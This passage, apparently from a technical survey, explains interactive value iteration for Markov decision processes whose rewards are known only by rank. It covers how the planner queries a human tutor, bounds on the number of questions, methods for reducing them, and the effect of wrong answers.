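- The estimates stay bounded and converge to the true rewards and transition probabilities with probability one.

The proof treats the optimal values of the current model as a moving target. These values depend continuously on the estimates, so the target converges to V. Eventually it stays so close to V that its remaining movements hardly matter, and each backup of a state reduces the maximum possible distance from the target by the factor γ.

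When only the reward is unknown, the error recursion gives a shorter argument. Suppose that from some time on the reward error is at most η, and that every value is within M of the optimum, where M is at least η/(1−γ). A backup then leaves the updated state within γM + η of its optimal value. This is at most M, so no backup can make the overall bound worse. Once every state has had at least one backup, the whole table is within γM + η, the same bound a full sweep gives, regardless of the order of the backups or how long they take. As the estimates improve, η goes to zero, and so does the value error.

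This argument does not use the second condition. The transitions are known and a tutor supplies the reward information, so the planner can update any state without the process ever visiting it. Gullapalli and Barto need the condition because their learner gets its data by acting, and it cannot improve its estimate for an action it no longer tries. When the second condition holds, simple averages and observed frequencies satisfy the third. Gullapalli and Barto note that trying every action forever conflicts with earning reward along the way, and they leave open how to balance the two.

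The theorem covers several algorithms that choose the order of their updates. Adaptive real-time dynamic programming updates the states that the process visits. Prioritised sweeping, by Moore and Atkeson, first updates the states where a backup is expected to be most useful. In Moore and Atkeson's experiments, it needed significantly less computation and fewer observations than Q-learning, which learns action values directly from experience without estimating a model. Gullapalli and Barto take this as a sign that methods with an explicit model deserve more attention than they were getting, though they ask for more research on which kind of method suits which problem.

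Their proof requires a look-up table, with a separate entry for the value of each state. Large problems have too many states for that, and a neural network or another fitted function has to stand in for the table. If the fitted function always stays within η of the backed-up values in every state, the recursion becomes

e(n+1) ≤ γe(n) + δ(n) + η,

and the value error ends up at or below η/(1−γ) even when the learner finds the exact reward. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, that is 0.1. But fitting methods usually keep the average error small over the states in their data, and this gives no such η for all states. The fit can also magnify the difference between two tables by more than a backup shrinks it, in which case the errors may grow from one round to the next, with a known reward as well as with a learned one.

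## Interactive value iteration: asking a person when a comparison is undecided

Interactive value iteration runs its sweeps without numbers for the rewards, unlike nonstationary value iteration, which uses whatever reward estimate is available at each sweep. The planner asks a human tutor only when it cannot determine which of two actions is better. Weng and Zanuttini (2013) proposed the method in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* for problems where people can rank the possible rewards but cannot put numbers on them.

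### Values without numbers

An ordinal-reward MDP has rewards from k ordered classes, r1 < r2 < … < rk, whose values are unknown. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) introduced this model and gave an example of why making up the values is risky. The example has two states and γ = 0.5. In state 1, action a gives a small reward and stays there, while action b gives a big reward but leads half the time to state 2, which gives no reward and leads back to state 1. Setting the three rewards to 0, 1 and 2 respects the ranking, and so does setting them to 0, 9 and 10, but the best action in state 1 differs. With the first set, b is worth 3.2 and a is worth 2. With the second, a is worth 18 and b is worth 16.

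The planner can postpone the numbers by replacing each reward with a vector of k entries, which has a 1 in the position of its class and zeros elsewhere. This turns the problem into a vector-reward MDP. Write e(s,a) for the vector that belongs to action a in state s. A backup first computes one count vector per action,

q̄(s,a) = e(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v̄(s′),

and then stores the best of them as v̄(s). After n sweeps, v̄(s) contains the expected discounted number of rewards of each class that the chosen actions collect in n steps. Its value under a reward r = (r1, …, rk) is the sum of counts times rewards, written v̄(s)·r. The only step that needs the reward is the choice of the best vector.

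*Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (Weng, 2012) proves that after n sweeps the entries of every count vector add up to 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹, because every step yields exactly one reward. Since the sums are equal, setting r1 to 0 and rk to 1, as in the running example, doesn't change any comparison during the sweeps. This leaves k − 2 reward values unknown when there are k classes. With two classes, none are unknown, so ordinary value iteration works.

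At the start, the admissible set contains all rewards with 0 = r1 ≤ r2 ≤ … ≤ rk = 1. These constraints are linear, so the set is a polytope. For three classes it is the interval from 0 to 1, and for four it is a triangle. The constraints let neighbouring classes have equal rewards, although the ranking is strict. *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, by Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, instead requires a small minimum gap between neighbours.

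### One backup

*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) gives pseudocode for the algorithm. In each state, the planner keeps the best count vector found so far and compares it with the vector of each remaining action. To compare two vectors x and y, it tries three methods in order, starting with the least demanding.

It begins with tail sums. Let Gⱼ(x) = xⱼ + … + xₖ, the discounted number of rewards of class j or better. If Gⱼ(x) ≥ Gⱼ(y) for every j, then x wins. We can see why by rewriting the value as

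x·r = r1·G₁(x) + (r2 − r1)·G₂(x) + … + (rk − rk₋₁)·Gₖ(x).

The gaps between neighbouring rewards are never negative, and G₁ is the same for both vectors, so if Gⱼ(x) ≥ Gⱼ(y) for every j, then x is at least as good as y under any reward that respects the ranking. The condition is also necessary, so comparing tail sums settles every comparison that the ranking alone can settle. If Gⱼ(x) < Gⱼ(y) for some j, then y is better under the reward that is 0 below class j and 1 from class j upwards, which belongs to the initial polytope.

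If neither vector wins this way, the planner uses the tutor's earlier answers in a linear program that minimises (x − y)·r over all admissible r. If the minimum is at least zero, x is at least as good as y whatever the true reward is, and x wins. Otherwise the planner solves the same program with x and y swapped. Each program is small, with k variables and one constraint for each gap and each earlier answer.

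If both minima are negative, each vector is strictly better for some admissible reward, and the planner must ask the tutor which is preferable. If the tutor chooses x, the planner keeps x and adds the constraint (x − y)·r ≥ 0. The plane (x − y)·r = 0 cuts through the polytope, and the constraint removes the side where y is strictly better. The constraint applies to comparisons in all states for the rest of the run.

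The same approach works when the unknowns are weights of features without a known order. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (2016), replace the tail sums with a simpler test: one vector is preferred to another if it is at least as large in every entry. They first approximate the set of all vectors that could be best for some user, without asking questions during the sweeps, and then search this set with questions. Several users can therefore share the slow part of the computation.

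### The two-state example

Suppose the true w in the running example is 0.6 and the planner knows only the ranking. The planner has no choice to make in s1, where the count vector after n sweeps is (0, 0, cₙ), with cₙ = 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. The table shows the comparisons in s0, with the count vectors written as sums.

| Sweep | "stay" | "go" | Choice | Admissible w afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
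| 1 | r2 | r1 | "stay", by tail sums | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 r2 | r1 + 0.9 r3 | "stay", by the tutor | 0.474 to 1 |
| 3 | 2.71 r2 | r1 + 1.71 r3 | "go", by the tutor | 0.474 to 0.631 |
| 4 | 0.9 r1 + r2 + 1.539 r3 | r1 + 2.439 r3 | "go", by the linear program | 0.474 to 0.631 |

In the second sweep, "stay" has the larger tail sum from class 2 upwards (1.9 against 0.9), but "go" has the larger one for class 3 (0.9 against 0). The linear program cannot decide the comparison either, because 1.9w − 0.9 can have either sign for w between 0 and 1. The tutor prefers "stay" (1.9 r2), since 1.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 is more than 0.9, and this answer implies that w is at least 0.9/1.9 = 0.474. In the third sweep, the tutor prefers "go", since 2.71 × 0.6 = 1.626 is less than 1.71, so w is at most 1.71/2.71 = 0.631.

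In the fourth sweep, "stay" minus "go" is r2 − 0.1 r1 − 0.9 r3, or w − 0.9. This is at most −0.269 for every admissible w, so the planner can decide without asking. Every later sweep gives the same difference, so the planner asks no more questions. It has found the optimal policy but has narrowed w only to an interval of width 0.157.

The single question of whether 10 r2 or r1 + 9 r3 is better would have been enough. The planner doesn't have these limit vectors in the second sweep, so it asks about a two-step problem instead. The answer to that question depends on whether w exceeds 0.474, a threshold that is irrelevant to the long-run choice.

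The number of such questions depends on w. As long as the tutor keeps preferring "stay", sweep n compares cₙ r2 with r1 + (cₙ − 1) r3, and the tutor's answer shows whether w exceeds 1 − 1/cₙ. These thresholds start at 0.474, 0.631 and 0.709 and rise towards 0.9. The questions stop at the first threshold above w.

| True w | Questions | Admissible w at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 to 0.474 |
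| 0.6 | 2 | 0.474 to 0.631 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 0.846 to 0.854 |
| 0.89 | 22 | 0.8891 to 0.8903 |
| 0.9 or more | one in every sweep after the first | from just below 0.9 to 1 |

The last row is the worst. If w is 0.95, "stay" is better in every sweep, so the tutor always gives the same answer, but no answer settles the next comparison. Much of this happens because the value table starts at zero. If it starts from the limit vectors of "go" instead, the first comparison is r2 against 0.1 r1 + 0.9 r3, and the answer settles all later comparisons, whatever w is.

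### Why the plan is optimal

Interactive value iteration has no reward error δ(n) to track. If the tutor's answers are true, the algorithm makes the same choices as ordinary value iteration would with the true reward.

The proof is by induction. Let r be the true reward and vₙ the table that ordinary value iteration computes with it. The claim is that v̄ₙ(s)·r = vₙ(s) for every state and every n. Both sides are zero at the start. If the claim holds after n sweeps, then

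q̄(s,a)·r = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) vₙ(s′),

which is the ordinary value of action a in the next sweep. It remains to show that the planner stores a vector with the largest such value. When the tutor chooses, this is true by assumption. When the tail sums or the linear program choose, the winner is at least as good for every admissible reward, and true answers never remove r from the admissible set. If two actions tie, both vectors have the same value under r, so it does not matter which one the planner stores.

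The guarantees for a known reward therefore still hold, including the usual stopping rule. The planner can use the policy π made up of the actions it chose in the last sweep. This policy satisfies T_π vₙ = vₙ₊₁, so the contraction property gives the same bound for V^π as before. Computing a greedy policy from the final table instead would require another round of comparisons and perhaps more questions.

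The induction uses only the fact that r agrees with every choice so far, which is true of every reward that is still admissible. The planner is therefore running value iteration for all of these rewards at once, and the final policy is ε-optimal for each. This guarantee is stronger than the task requires, which explains the superfluous questions in the example. The algorithm settles each comparison in the early sweeps exactly, even though discounting would soon make a wrong choice there irrelevant.

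### How many questions

With S states and A actions, a sweep makes at most S(A−1) comparisons between actions, and each comparison needs at most one question. The first sweep needs none, since it compares single rewards whose order is known. N sweeps therefore need at most

S(A−1)(N−1)

questions. The rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the sweeps start from zero, so sweep n changes no value by more than γⁿ⁻¹. This determines how many sweeps are enough for an ε-optimal policy:

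N ≤ 2 + ln(2γ/(ε(1−γ)))/(1−γ).

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the exact count is 51 sweeps. In the running example, only s0 offers a choice, so the planner can ask at most 50 questions, and it asks all 50 when w = 0.95. Without further assumptions, the bound cannot be improved for this algorithm. At γ = 0.99, the count is 757 sweeps, and a tutor with w = 0.995 has to answer 756 questions.

Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions before the algorithm finds an optimal policy is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem. The strength of this result depends on what counts as size. The bound above grows linearly in S and A and logarithmically in 1/ε, so each further digit of precision adds only a fixed amount to it when S, A and γ are held fixed. But it also grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), apart from a logarithmic factor. Each digit added to γ, from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, multiplies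 the bound by more than ten. The bound is therefore polynomial only if γ is fixed, or if the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) counts as part of the size.

An exactly optimal policy requires an assumption about the reward as well. For w = 0.89, 0.899 and 0.8999, the planner in the running example asks 22, 43 and 65 questions before it switches to "go". The number grows without limit as w approaches 0.9 from below, although S, A and γ stay the same. *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Value Free Solvers* (2024) cites Feinberg and Huang's (2014) corresponding result for a known reward. They showed that value iteration is not strongly polynomial, so no polynomial in the number of states and actions alone bounds its work. If the true reward and all other numbers have a limited number of digits, the gap between the best and second-best action cannot be arbitrarily small, and a polynomial bound that also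 depends on the number of digits is possible. But few people's preferences between a late parcel and a scratched floor are exact to a certain digit, so ε-optimality is the more sensible target here.

### A stopping test that can fail

Because the reward is unknown, the planner can't measure how much a sweep changes the values. The pseudocode of Gilbert and colleagues instead compares successive count vectors and stops when ‖v̄ₙ − v̄ₙ₋₁‖ < ε. This is safe for small enough ε, because the values hardly change if the vectors hardly change. If the norm is the largest change in any entry, ε has to be smaller by a factor of k − 1, because the changes in several classes can add up.

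The converse is false, because two policies can have equal values and very different count vectors. For example, suppose a state called "start" has two actions. Action a gives r1 and leads to the state "high", and action b gives r2 and leads to "low". After that, the process alternates forever between "high", which gives r3, and "low", which gives r1. If γ = 0.9 and w = 9/19 (about 0.474), both actions have the same value, about 4.737.

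Over any finite number of steps, actions a and b are not quite equal. The one that ends on a "high" reward is ahead, which is b in odd sweeps and a in even ones. The margin is multiplied by 0.9 each sweep but never reaches zero. The values converge as usual, but the stored count vector ends up alternating between about (5.26, 0, 4.74) and (4.74, 1, 4.26). Its second entry changes by 1 in every sweep, so the test never succeeds for any ε below 1.

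The questions never end in this case either. From the second sweep on, the tutor's answers imply that w is at most 0.9, at least 0.09, at most 0.819, at least 0.163, and so on. Each threshold falls strictly inside the interval left by the previous answers. With this stopping test, we can therefore guarantee a limit on the number of questions only if we exclude such ties. An exact tie is unlikely if w can be any real number, and a near tie only delays the end of the questions. If w differs from 9/19 by 0.001, the alternation lasts for about 60 sweeps.

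To repair the test, the planner can either fix the number of sweeps N in advance or use linear programs to find the largest and smallest values of (v̄ₙ − v̄ₙ₋₁)·r over the admissible set, and stop when both are close enough to zero in every state. The linear-program test never needs more than N sweeps, because the sweeps are ordinary value iteration for every admissible reward. In the tie example, the interval for w shrinks around 9/19 and this test succeeds even though the vectors keep jumping.

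### Measured numbers of questions

Weng and Zanuttini report that the approach was efficient in their experiments. Gilbert and colleagues later implemented the original algorithm as a baseline for their improvements and published the number of questions it asked. They used γ = 0.95 and a stopping threshold of 0.001, and averaged over 20 runs with randomly generated rewards. A run with these settings takes about 136 sweeps unless a late change of action prolongs it. The limits in the last column are based on this number of sweeps.

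| Problem | States | Actions | Questions asked | S(A−1)(N−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs, 10 reward classes | 100 | 5 | about 80 | 54,000 |
| Random MDPs, 10 reward classes | 300 | 5 | about 120 | 162,000 |
| Autonomic computing | 90 | 10 | 189 | about 109,000 |
| Coach | 630 | 7 | 170 | about 510,000 |

In the autonomic computing problem, the planner divides resources between two servers while the demand on each changes at random. In Coach, the planner helps a person with dementia through a task such as washing hands. It chooses how intrusively to intervene, from mild prompts up to calling a caregiver.

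The planner asks far fewer questions than the limit allows because all states share the same few unknowns. With ten classes, eight numbers are unknown, and an answer about one state narrows their possible values for every other state. After a few dozen answers, the polytope is so small that the linear program can decide nearly every comparison. This explanation also fits Gilbert and colleagues' observation that the number of reward classes affects the number of questions much more than the number of states does. Adding states creates more comparisons over the same polytope, while adding classes increases its dimension.

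Falling well below a loose upper bound is weak evidence of efficiency, though. It is more informative to compare the algorithm with learning the reward first from the same tutor. To locate r4, for example, the planner can ask whether r4 is better than a mixture of half r1 and half r10, then halve the remaining interval with each further question. Ten answers for each of the eight missing rewards, 80 in total, determine them all to within 0.0005. By the bound 2δ/(1−γ), the resulting plan loses at most 0.02, regardless of the number of states. The original interactive algorithm needed about as many questions for 100 states and about 50% more for 300. In these tests, interleaving questions with planning therefore saved no questions over plain bisection. It did save questions in the running example, where one or two were enough when w was 0.6 or less. Gilbert and colleagues cut the counts considerably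 by changing when and in what order the planner asks its questions.

### What the tutor has to be able to do

The algorithm assumes that the model's transition probabilities are exact. The count vectors depend on them, so an error would make the planner ask about bundles of rewards that its plans do not deliver. The algorithm's assumptions about the tutor are more demanding.

As Weng and colleagues point out, the original method assumes a tutor who makes no errors. Suppose w is 0.95 and the tutor answers the first question wrongly, preferring r1 + 0.9 r3 to 1.9 r2. The planner then restricts w to at most 0.474, chooses "go" from then on, loses 0.5 by doing so, and never asks again. The planner asks only when either answer would leave some admissible rewards, so a wrong answer never produces a contradiction that would reveal the mistake. Handling errors requires a model of how often the tutor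 is wrong.

It must also be possible to represent the tutor's preferences with numbers. Weng (2011) derives this from a few axioms about bundles of rewards. The tutor must be able to compare any two bundles, and the comparisons must be transitive. Adding the same rewards to both bundles must not change the preference. Any advantage, however small, must outweigh any other if repeated often enough. These conditions hold exactly when each class can be assigned a number such that the tutor always prefers the bundle with the larger sum.

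Real preferences can violate each of these assumptions. Someone who would not accept a scratched floor for any number of punctual parcels violates the last one. A customer who forgives one late parcel but not three in a row violates an even earlier assumption, that only the discounted counts matter and not the order of events. Then no reward on these classes describes what the tutor wants, but the algorithm still returns a plan.

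Finally, the tutor has to judge fractional bundles. Gilbert and colleagues give a whole-number example, in which the tutor says whether r1 and r3 together are as good as two times r2. They consider such comparisons much easier than stating the rewards, and easier than the bound queries in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan, 2012), where the tutor says whether a single reward exceeds a given number. In practice, the questions look more like 2.71 r2 against r1 + 1.71 r3. Multiplying by 100 removes the fractions, but the tutor then has to judge a bundle of 271 late parcels against the other side.

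A lottery is easier to picture than a bundle of rewards. Both vectors have the same sum, so dividing by it turns each into a probability distribution over the classes. Weng (2012) shows that comparing these distributions is equivalent to comparing the vectors, provided that scaling both bundles equally doesn't change the preference. The question from the second sweep then becomes whether getting r2 for certain is better than a 47.4% chance of r3 and otherwise r1. Decision theorists have long used questions of this form to measure utilities. With ten classes, both options can be lotteries over all ten outcomes, with probabilities that differ only slightly. In the experiments of Gilbert and colleagues, a simulated tutor with exact numerical rewards gave the answers, so the results don't show how reliably people answer such questions.

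## How to ask fewer questions, and what to do with wrong answers

The original interactive value iteration algorithm asks the tutor as soon as it meets two count vectors it cannot compare. Some of these questions concern actions that a third action beats anyway. Others settle a choice in an early sweep that has almost no effect on the final plan. In *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, Gilbert and colleagues avoid many of these questions by changing when the planner asks, in what order, and how exact it has to be at the start.

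### Delaying and ranking the questions

The modified algorithm first computes the vectors of all actions in all states, instead of comparing the actions of a state one by one. It then uses tail sums or the linear program to remove every vector that another vector in the same state beats, before asking about the rest.

Suppose s0 in the running example had a third action that gives r2 and leads to s1. In the second sweep its vector is r2 + 0.9 r3, which beats both "stay" (1.9 r2) and "go" (r1 + 0.9 r3) under any reward that respects the ranking. If the original algorithm reaches "stay" and "go" first, it needs a query to determine which of them is better, while the modified algorithm needs no query.

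After each answer, the planner filters the vectors of all states again, so one answer can settle several pending questions. It therefore helps to ask the most informative question first. Gilbert and colleagues try three scores for ranking the questions. Let x and y be two vectors that the planner cannot yet compare.

The Q-score counts the other pending questions that an answer would settle. If n(x ≻ y) is their number when the tutor prefers x, then

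Q-score = min{ n(x ≻ y), n(y ≻ x) }.

Taking the minimum guards against getting the less helpful answer. With N pending questions, scoring each one requires solving up to 4(N−1) linear programs, so ranking 100 questions can require solving almost 40,000.

The K-score reuses the linear programs from the filtering step. Let K(x,y) be the minimum of (x − y)·r over all admissible r, divided by ‖x − y‖. Both K(x,y) and K(y,x) are negative, since otherwise the filter would have removed one of the vectors. The score is

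K-score = min{ |K(x,y)|, |K(y,x)| }.

With the Euclidean norm, the two numbers are the distances from the plane (x − y)·r = 0 to the farthest admissible reward on each side. If the score is large, either answer would probably cut off a large part of the polytope. This is a rough guide, because a long, thin corner can reach far from the plane but contain little volume.

The S-score estimates the volumes by drawing random rewards from the polytope (5,000 in the tests) and counting how many lie on each side of the plane:

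S-score = min{ samples that favour x, samples that favour y }.

The K-score and the S-score measure how much an answer narrows down the reward, not how much it helps the plan. If w can be anything from 0 to 1 in the running example, a question with its threshold at 0.5 gets an S-score of about 2,500, while the question with its threshold at 0.9 gets only about 500, even though it settles the whole problem. The Q-score is more closely related to the decisions, but it only counts questions from the current sweep. A planner with a belief about the reward can instead rank questions by how much the answer is expected to improve the plan.

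### Tolerating errors in early sweeps

The third change loosens the linear-program test. In sweep t, x counts as beating y if (x − y)·r is at least −err(t), rather than at least zero, for every admissible r. The tolerance err(t) shrinks to zero as t grows. The tests use err(t) = e^(−t), which is 0.37 in the first sweep and below 0.01 from the fifth. The algorithm cannot stop until err(t) falls below a small δ. With δ = 10⁻⁷ this takes 17 sweeps, far fewer than the run needs anyway.

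Gilbert and colleagues don't prove that this version converges, but the error recursion for nonstationary value iteration supplies a proof. Each removal under the loosened test costs at most err(t) under the true reward, and a state with A actions has at most A−1 removals per sweep. If e(t) is the value error after t sweeps, then

e(t) ≤ γe(t−1) + (A−1)·err(t).

Since err(t) tends to zero, so does e(t). With e^(−t), γ = 0.95 and five actions, the tolerated errors add at most 2.5γⁿ to the bound after n sweeps. The ordinary bound can start as high as 20γⁿ, so the delay is at most three sweeps. The tolerance never adds a constraint to the polytope, so a wrong removal can't exclude the true reward. (The filter has to remove vectors one at a time. Otherwise two vectors within the tolerance of each other could both disappear.)

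Early errors may steer the sweeps towards poor actions, so that the planner asks about vectors an exact run would never have produced. The number of questions saved depends on how fast the tolerance shrinks. In the running example with w = 0.95, the original algorithm asks 50 questions in 51 sweeps, and a tolerance of e^(−t) saves none. With the slower tolerance 0.9ᵗ, the planner asks only 10, in sweeps 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, 22, 29, 36, 43 and 50, but the guarantee on the final plan weakens by about 0.05, which is the last tolerance divided by 1−γ.

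### Measured savings

Gilbert and colleagues tested the changes on the same problems as the original algorithm, again with γ = 0.95 and results averaged over 20 runs. The table shows the number of questions as each change is added to the previous ones. For the random MDPs, the ranking used is the S-score.

| Version | Random MDPs, 300 states | Server allocation | Dementia assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
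| Original algorithm | about 120 | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Delayed questions | about 85 | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Delayed and ranked | about 55 | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| Delayed, ranked and tolerant | about 40 | 66.3 | 71.2 |

The full version asks 58% to 67% fewer questions than the original. Delay alone accounts for a large part of the reduction, without any loss of accuracy. How much the other two changes contribute depends on the order in which they are added. In the random MDPs, delay plus tolerance did better than delay plus ranking, which surprised Gilbert and colleagues. The three scores performed similarly. The S-score was slightly ahead, but without a measure of the spread between runs, this is weak evidence for preferring it.

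The original algorithm did no better than plain bisection, which takes about 80 questions for ten classes. The full version needs about 40. With 40 questions, bisection could still leave each reward off by about 0.016, and the general bound would allow a loss of up to 0.6. Using the plan to choose questions therefore reduces the number needed, as long as the planner doesn't ask them too early.

The number of questions still depends more on the number of reward classes than on the number of states, especially in the full version, where it grows very slowly as states are added. The tutors were simulated here too.

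### Keeping every vector and asking at the end

We can delay the questions further by keeping several vectors per state after a sweep. In a preliminary test, Gilbert and colleagues asked questions only after every third sweep, and about 25 questions were enough for a random MDP with 50 states, five actions and ten classes. They warn that the sets of vectors can become very large.

The extreme version asks nothing until the sweeps are over. White (1982), in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes*, introduced the sweeps for it, as a way to handle several objectives at once. Each state s stores a set U(s) of vectors instead of a single one. A backup forms every vector

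r̄(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v̄(s′), with one v̄(s′) from each U(s′),

for every action a, where r̄(s,a) is the reward vector of the action. It then deletes the dominated vectors, those that some other vector equals or exceeds in every entry. For ordered reward classes, the entries to compare are the tail sums. As the number of sweeps grows, the sets converge to the undominated values of all policies, including policies that change their action over time.

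The sets grow because the backup combines every vector from one next state with every vector from the others. With five actions, five possible next states per action and five vectors in each of their sets, a backup produces 5 × 5⁵ = 15,625 candidates. Deleting dominated vectors may not help much. *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision* (Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas, 2020) gives an example with a single state, γ = 1/2 and two actions with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every sequence of actions has a different value, and no value dominates another because the two entries of each value always add up to the same total. After 20 sweeps, the state stores more than a million vectors.

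Mandow and colleagues prove that the sets stay manageable if episodes have a limited length, rewards are bounded integers, transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting. If any of these conditions fails, the number of undominated value vectors can grow exponentially. In one of their tests, a submarine moves right or down through a grid towards treasures on the sea floor, and with probability 0.2 it drifts in the other direction. As the grid widens from one column to six, the number of undominated vectors at the starting state grows from 1 to 2, 6, 56, 3,542 and 34,243. With seven columns, the computation exceeded the time limit of 96 hours.

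Rounding the entries after each sweep limits the size of the sets because many vectors become identical. With entries rounded to 0.02, Mandow and colleagues solved all ten grid sizes and stored 491 vectors for the starting state of the largest grid. Their measure of solution quality barely changed at this precision. At coarser precisions it was sometimes higher than for the exact solution, so some rounded vectors must overstate what any policy can achieve.

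White's equations can also fail when the number of steps is fixed. *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) gives an MDP with two states, two actions and three decisions. Its 64 policies have 6 undominated values, but White's equations return those 6 and 7 other vectors. This happens because the equations let the plan after the next step depend on which state that step reached. If two routes later lead to the same state, a policy that depends only on the current state and time must continue the same way after both. The equations are correct if policies may depend on the states already visited, if transitions are deterministic, or if there are at most two decisions. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) avoids the recursion and finds all undominated deterministic policies with a multi-objective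 linear program.

The seven extra vectors neither help nor harm a planner that only needs to find the best plan under one unknown reward. For any fixed reward, some policy without memory is optimal, so none of the extra vectors can be strictly best.

### Keeping only vectors that could be best

Many other undominated vectors are useless for the same reason. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, illustrate this with guinea pigs that can run to one of four stashes of food. The stashes hold hay and carrot in the amounts (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). No other stash has at least as much of both foods as the last one, so White's method keeps all four. If a guinea pig gives hay the weight h and carrot 1−h, the last stash is worth 0.4 + 0.3h. That exceeds the third stash's value of 0.6 only when h is above 2/3, and the first stash, worth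 h, is then better than both. No guinea pig with such weights should therefore run to the last stash.

Their algorithm, convex-hull value iteration, keeps only the corner points of the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the vectors. In each sweep it computes

Q(s,a) = r̄(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) hull( ⋃ Q(s′,a′) ),

where the union runs over the actions a′ in the next state. The weighted sum contains every sum of one vector from each hull, and the algorithm reduces it to its corners again.

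To prove that this loses nothing, fix any reward r. The best combination of vectors takes the best vector for each next state separately, so

max Σ P(s′|s,a) v̄(s′)·r = Σ P(s′|s,a) max v̄(s′)·r.

The right-hand side is what an ordinary backup computes for r. A linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, so discarding the other vectors doesn't change the maximum. The sets therefore contain the result of ordinary value iteration for every reward and converge at the same rate.

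In the example of Mandow and colleagues, the hull has two corners instead of a million vectors. In the running example, White's method stores 51 vectors for s0 after 51 sweeps, one for always staying and the others for staying some number of steps and then going. The hull contains only "always stay" and "go at once". The planner can choose between them by asking one question, whether w is above or below 0.8995. If w lies between this threshold and 0.9, the planner chooses wrongly but loses less than 0.01.

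In general, the hull can still be large. Barrett and Narayanan note that in the worst case, each of the A^S deterministic policies is best for some weights. Adding two hulls with n corners in d dimensions can take on the order of n^(2⌊d/2⌋) operations. They suggest keeping d at about five or below, or using known constraints on the weights to discard part of the hull. The known order of the rewards provides such constraints.

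### Clustering advantages

Alizadeh and colleagues build an approximation of the hull by improving policies in groups. For a policy π with count vectors v̄^π, they define the advantage of action a in state s as

Ā(s,a) = β(s) [ r̄(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v̄^π(s′) − v̄^π(s) ],

where β(s) is the probability of starting in s. The advantage is a vector that shows how the expected counts change if the first action in s is a and the process follows π afterwards. With 128 states and 5 actions, each policy has 640 advantages, and turning each into a new policy would soon produce too many.

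The algorithm instead groups advantages that point in similar directions, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Each group gives one new policy that makes all the group's changes at once. The planner adds the group's advantages to the old vector and keeps the new vector if it lies outside the current hull and is not within ε of a stored one. It repeats this until the hull stops growing. *Advantage Based Value Iteration For Markov Decision Processes With Unknown Rewards* (2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also used clusters, but its algorithm asks the user questions during the sweeps.

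Alizadeh and colleagues add the advantages to the old vector and treat the sum as the new policy's value. The sum is exact only if the policy changes for a single step. In the running example with w = 0.95, switching from "go" to "stay" for one step gains 0.05, while staying forever gains 0.5. Further rounds can close this gap, as further sweeps do, but a test that discards small changes may end the search before the gap closes.

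When the set is complete, the planner samples 1,000 admissible rewards, queries the user about the pair of vectors that divides these rewards most evenly, and repeats this until one vector is left. Alizadeh and colleagues compared this method with the original interactive algorithm, using 50 simulated users and five random MDPs with 128 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.95. The table shows their results for ε = 0.1. In the table, d is the length of the reward vector and the error is the shortfall from the optimal value.

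| d | Vectors kept | Questions at the end | Questions, original | Error, at the end | Error, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 154.4 | 16.0 | 42.2 | 0.149 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 32.2 | 15.7 | 67.8 | 0.519 | 0.493 |

Asking at the end saves well over half of the questions. For d = 2, it also saves computing time if many users share the same set. For d = 3, building the set took 52 minutes and the search then took almost four minutes per user, while a complete run of the original algorithm took seven seconds. Asking at the end is therefore slower for d = 3 however many users share the set, and its only benefit is fewer questions.

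The results for d = 4 are doubtful. One would expect more vectors than for d = 3, but the algorithm found far fewer. With ε = 0.2 it kept only 4.0 vectors on average, which is the number it starts with, so the search probably ended almost immediately. Both this algorithm and the original have an error of about 0.5, although the original should have almost none with truthful answers and enough sweeps.

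### What one wrong answer does

All the methods so far turn each answer into a permanent constraint. A wrong answer therefore excludes the true reward, and later answers cannot restore it because they can only shrink the polytope.

The damage from a wrong answer depends on how far the true reward lies from the new boundary. Suppose w is 0.6 and the tutor makes a mistake in the third sweep of the running example, where "go" is only slightly better than "stay". The planner concludes that w is at least 0.631. In the next sweep it asks whether w exceeds 0.709, gets a correct answer, and chooses "go" from then on. The planner has ruled out the true reward, but its plan is still optimal. The wrong first answer in the earlier example with w = 0.95 did more harm because it left the planner with the wrong plan permanently.

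The tutor is likely to make at least one mistake over a whole run. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that 40 answers are all right is 13%, and for 120 answers it is 0.2%. Asking fewer questions therefore makes an error less likely. But efficient questions tend to be harder to answer. As the polytope shrinks around the true reward, any question that cuts it in half compares two bundles that the tutor values almost equally, and these comparisons are the easiest to get wrong.

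The simplest way to handle wrong answers is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability 0.1. A majority of three is then wrong with probability 0.028, and the chance that all 40 majorities are correct is only about 32%. To raise this to 95%, the planner needs nine answers per question, or about 5.6 on average if it stops as soon as one side has five votes. Even with early stopping, 40 questions require more than 220 answers on average.

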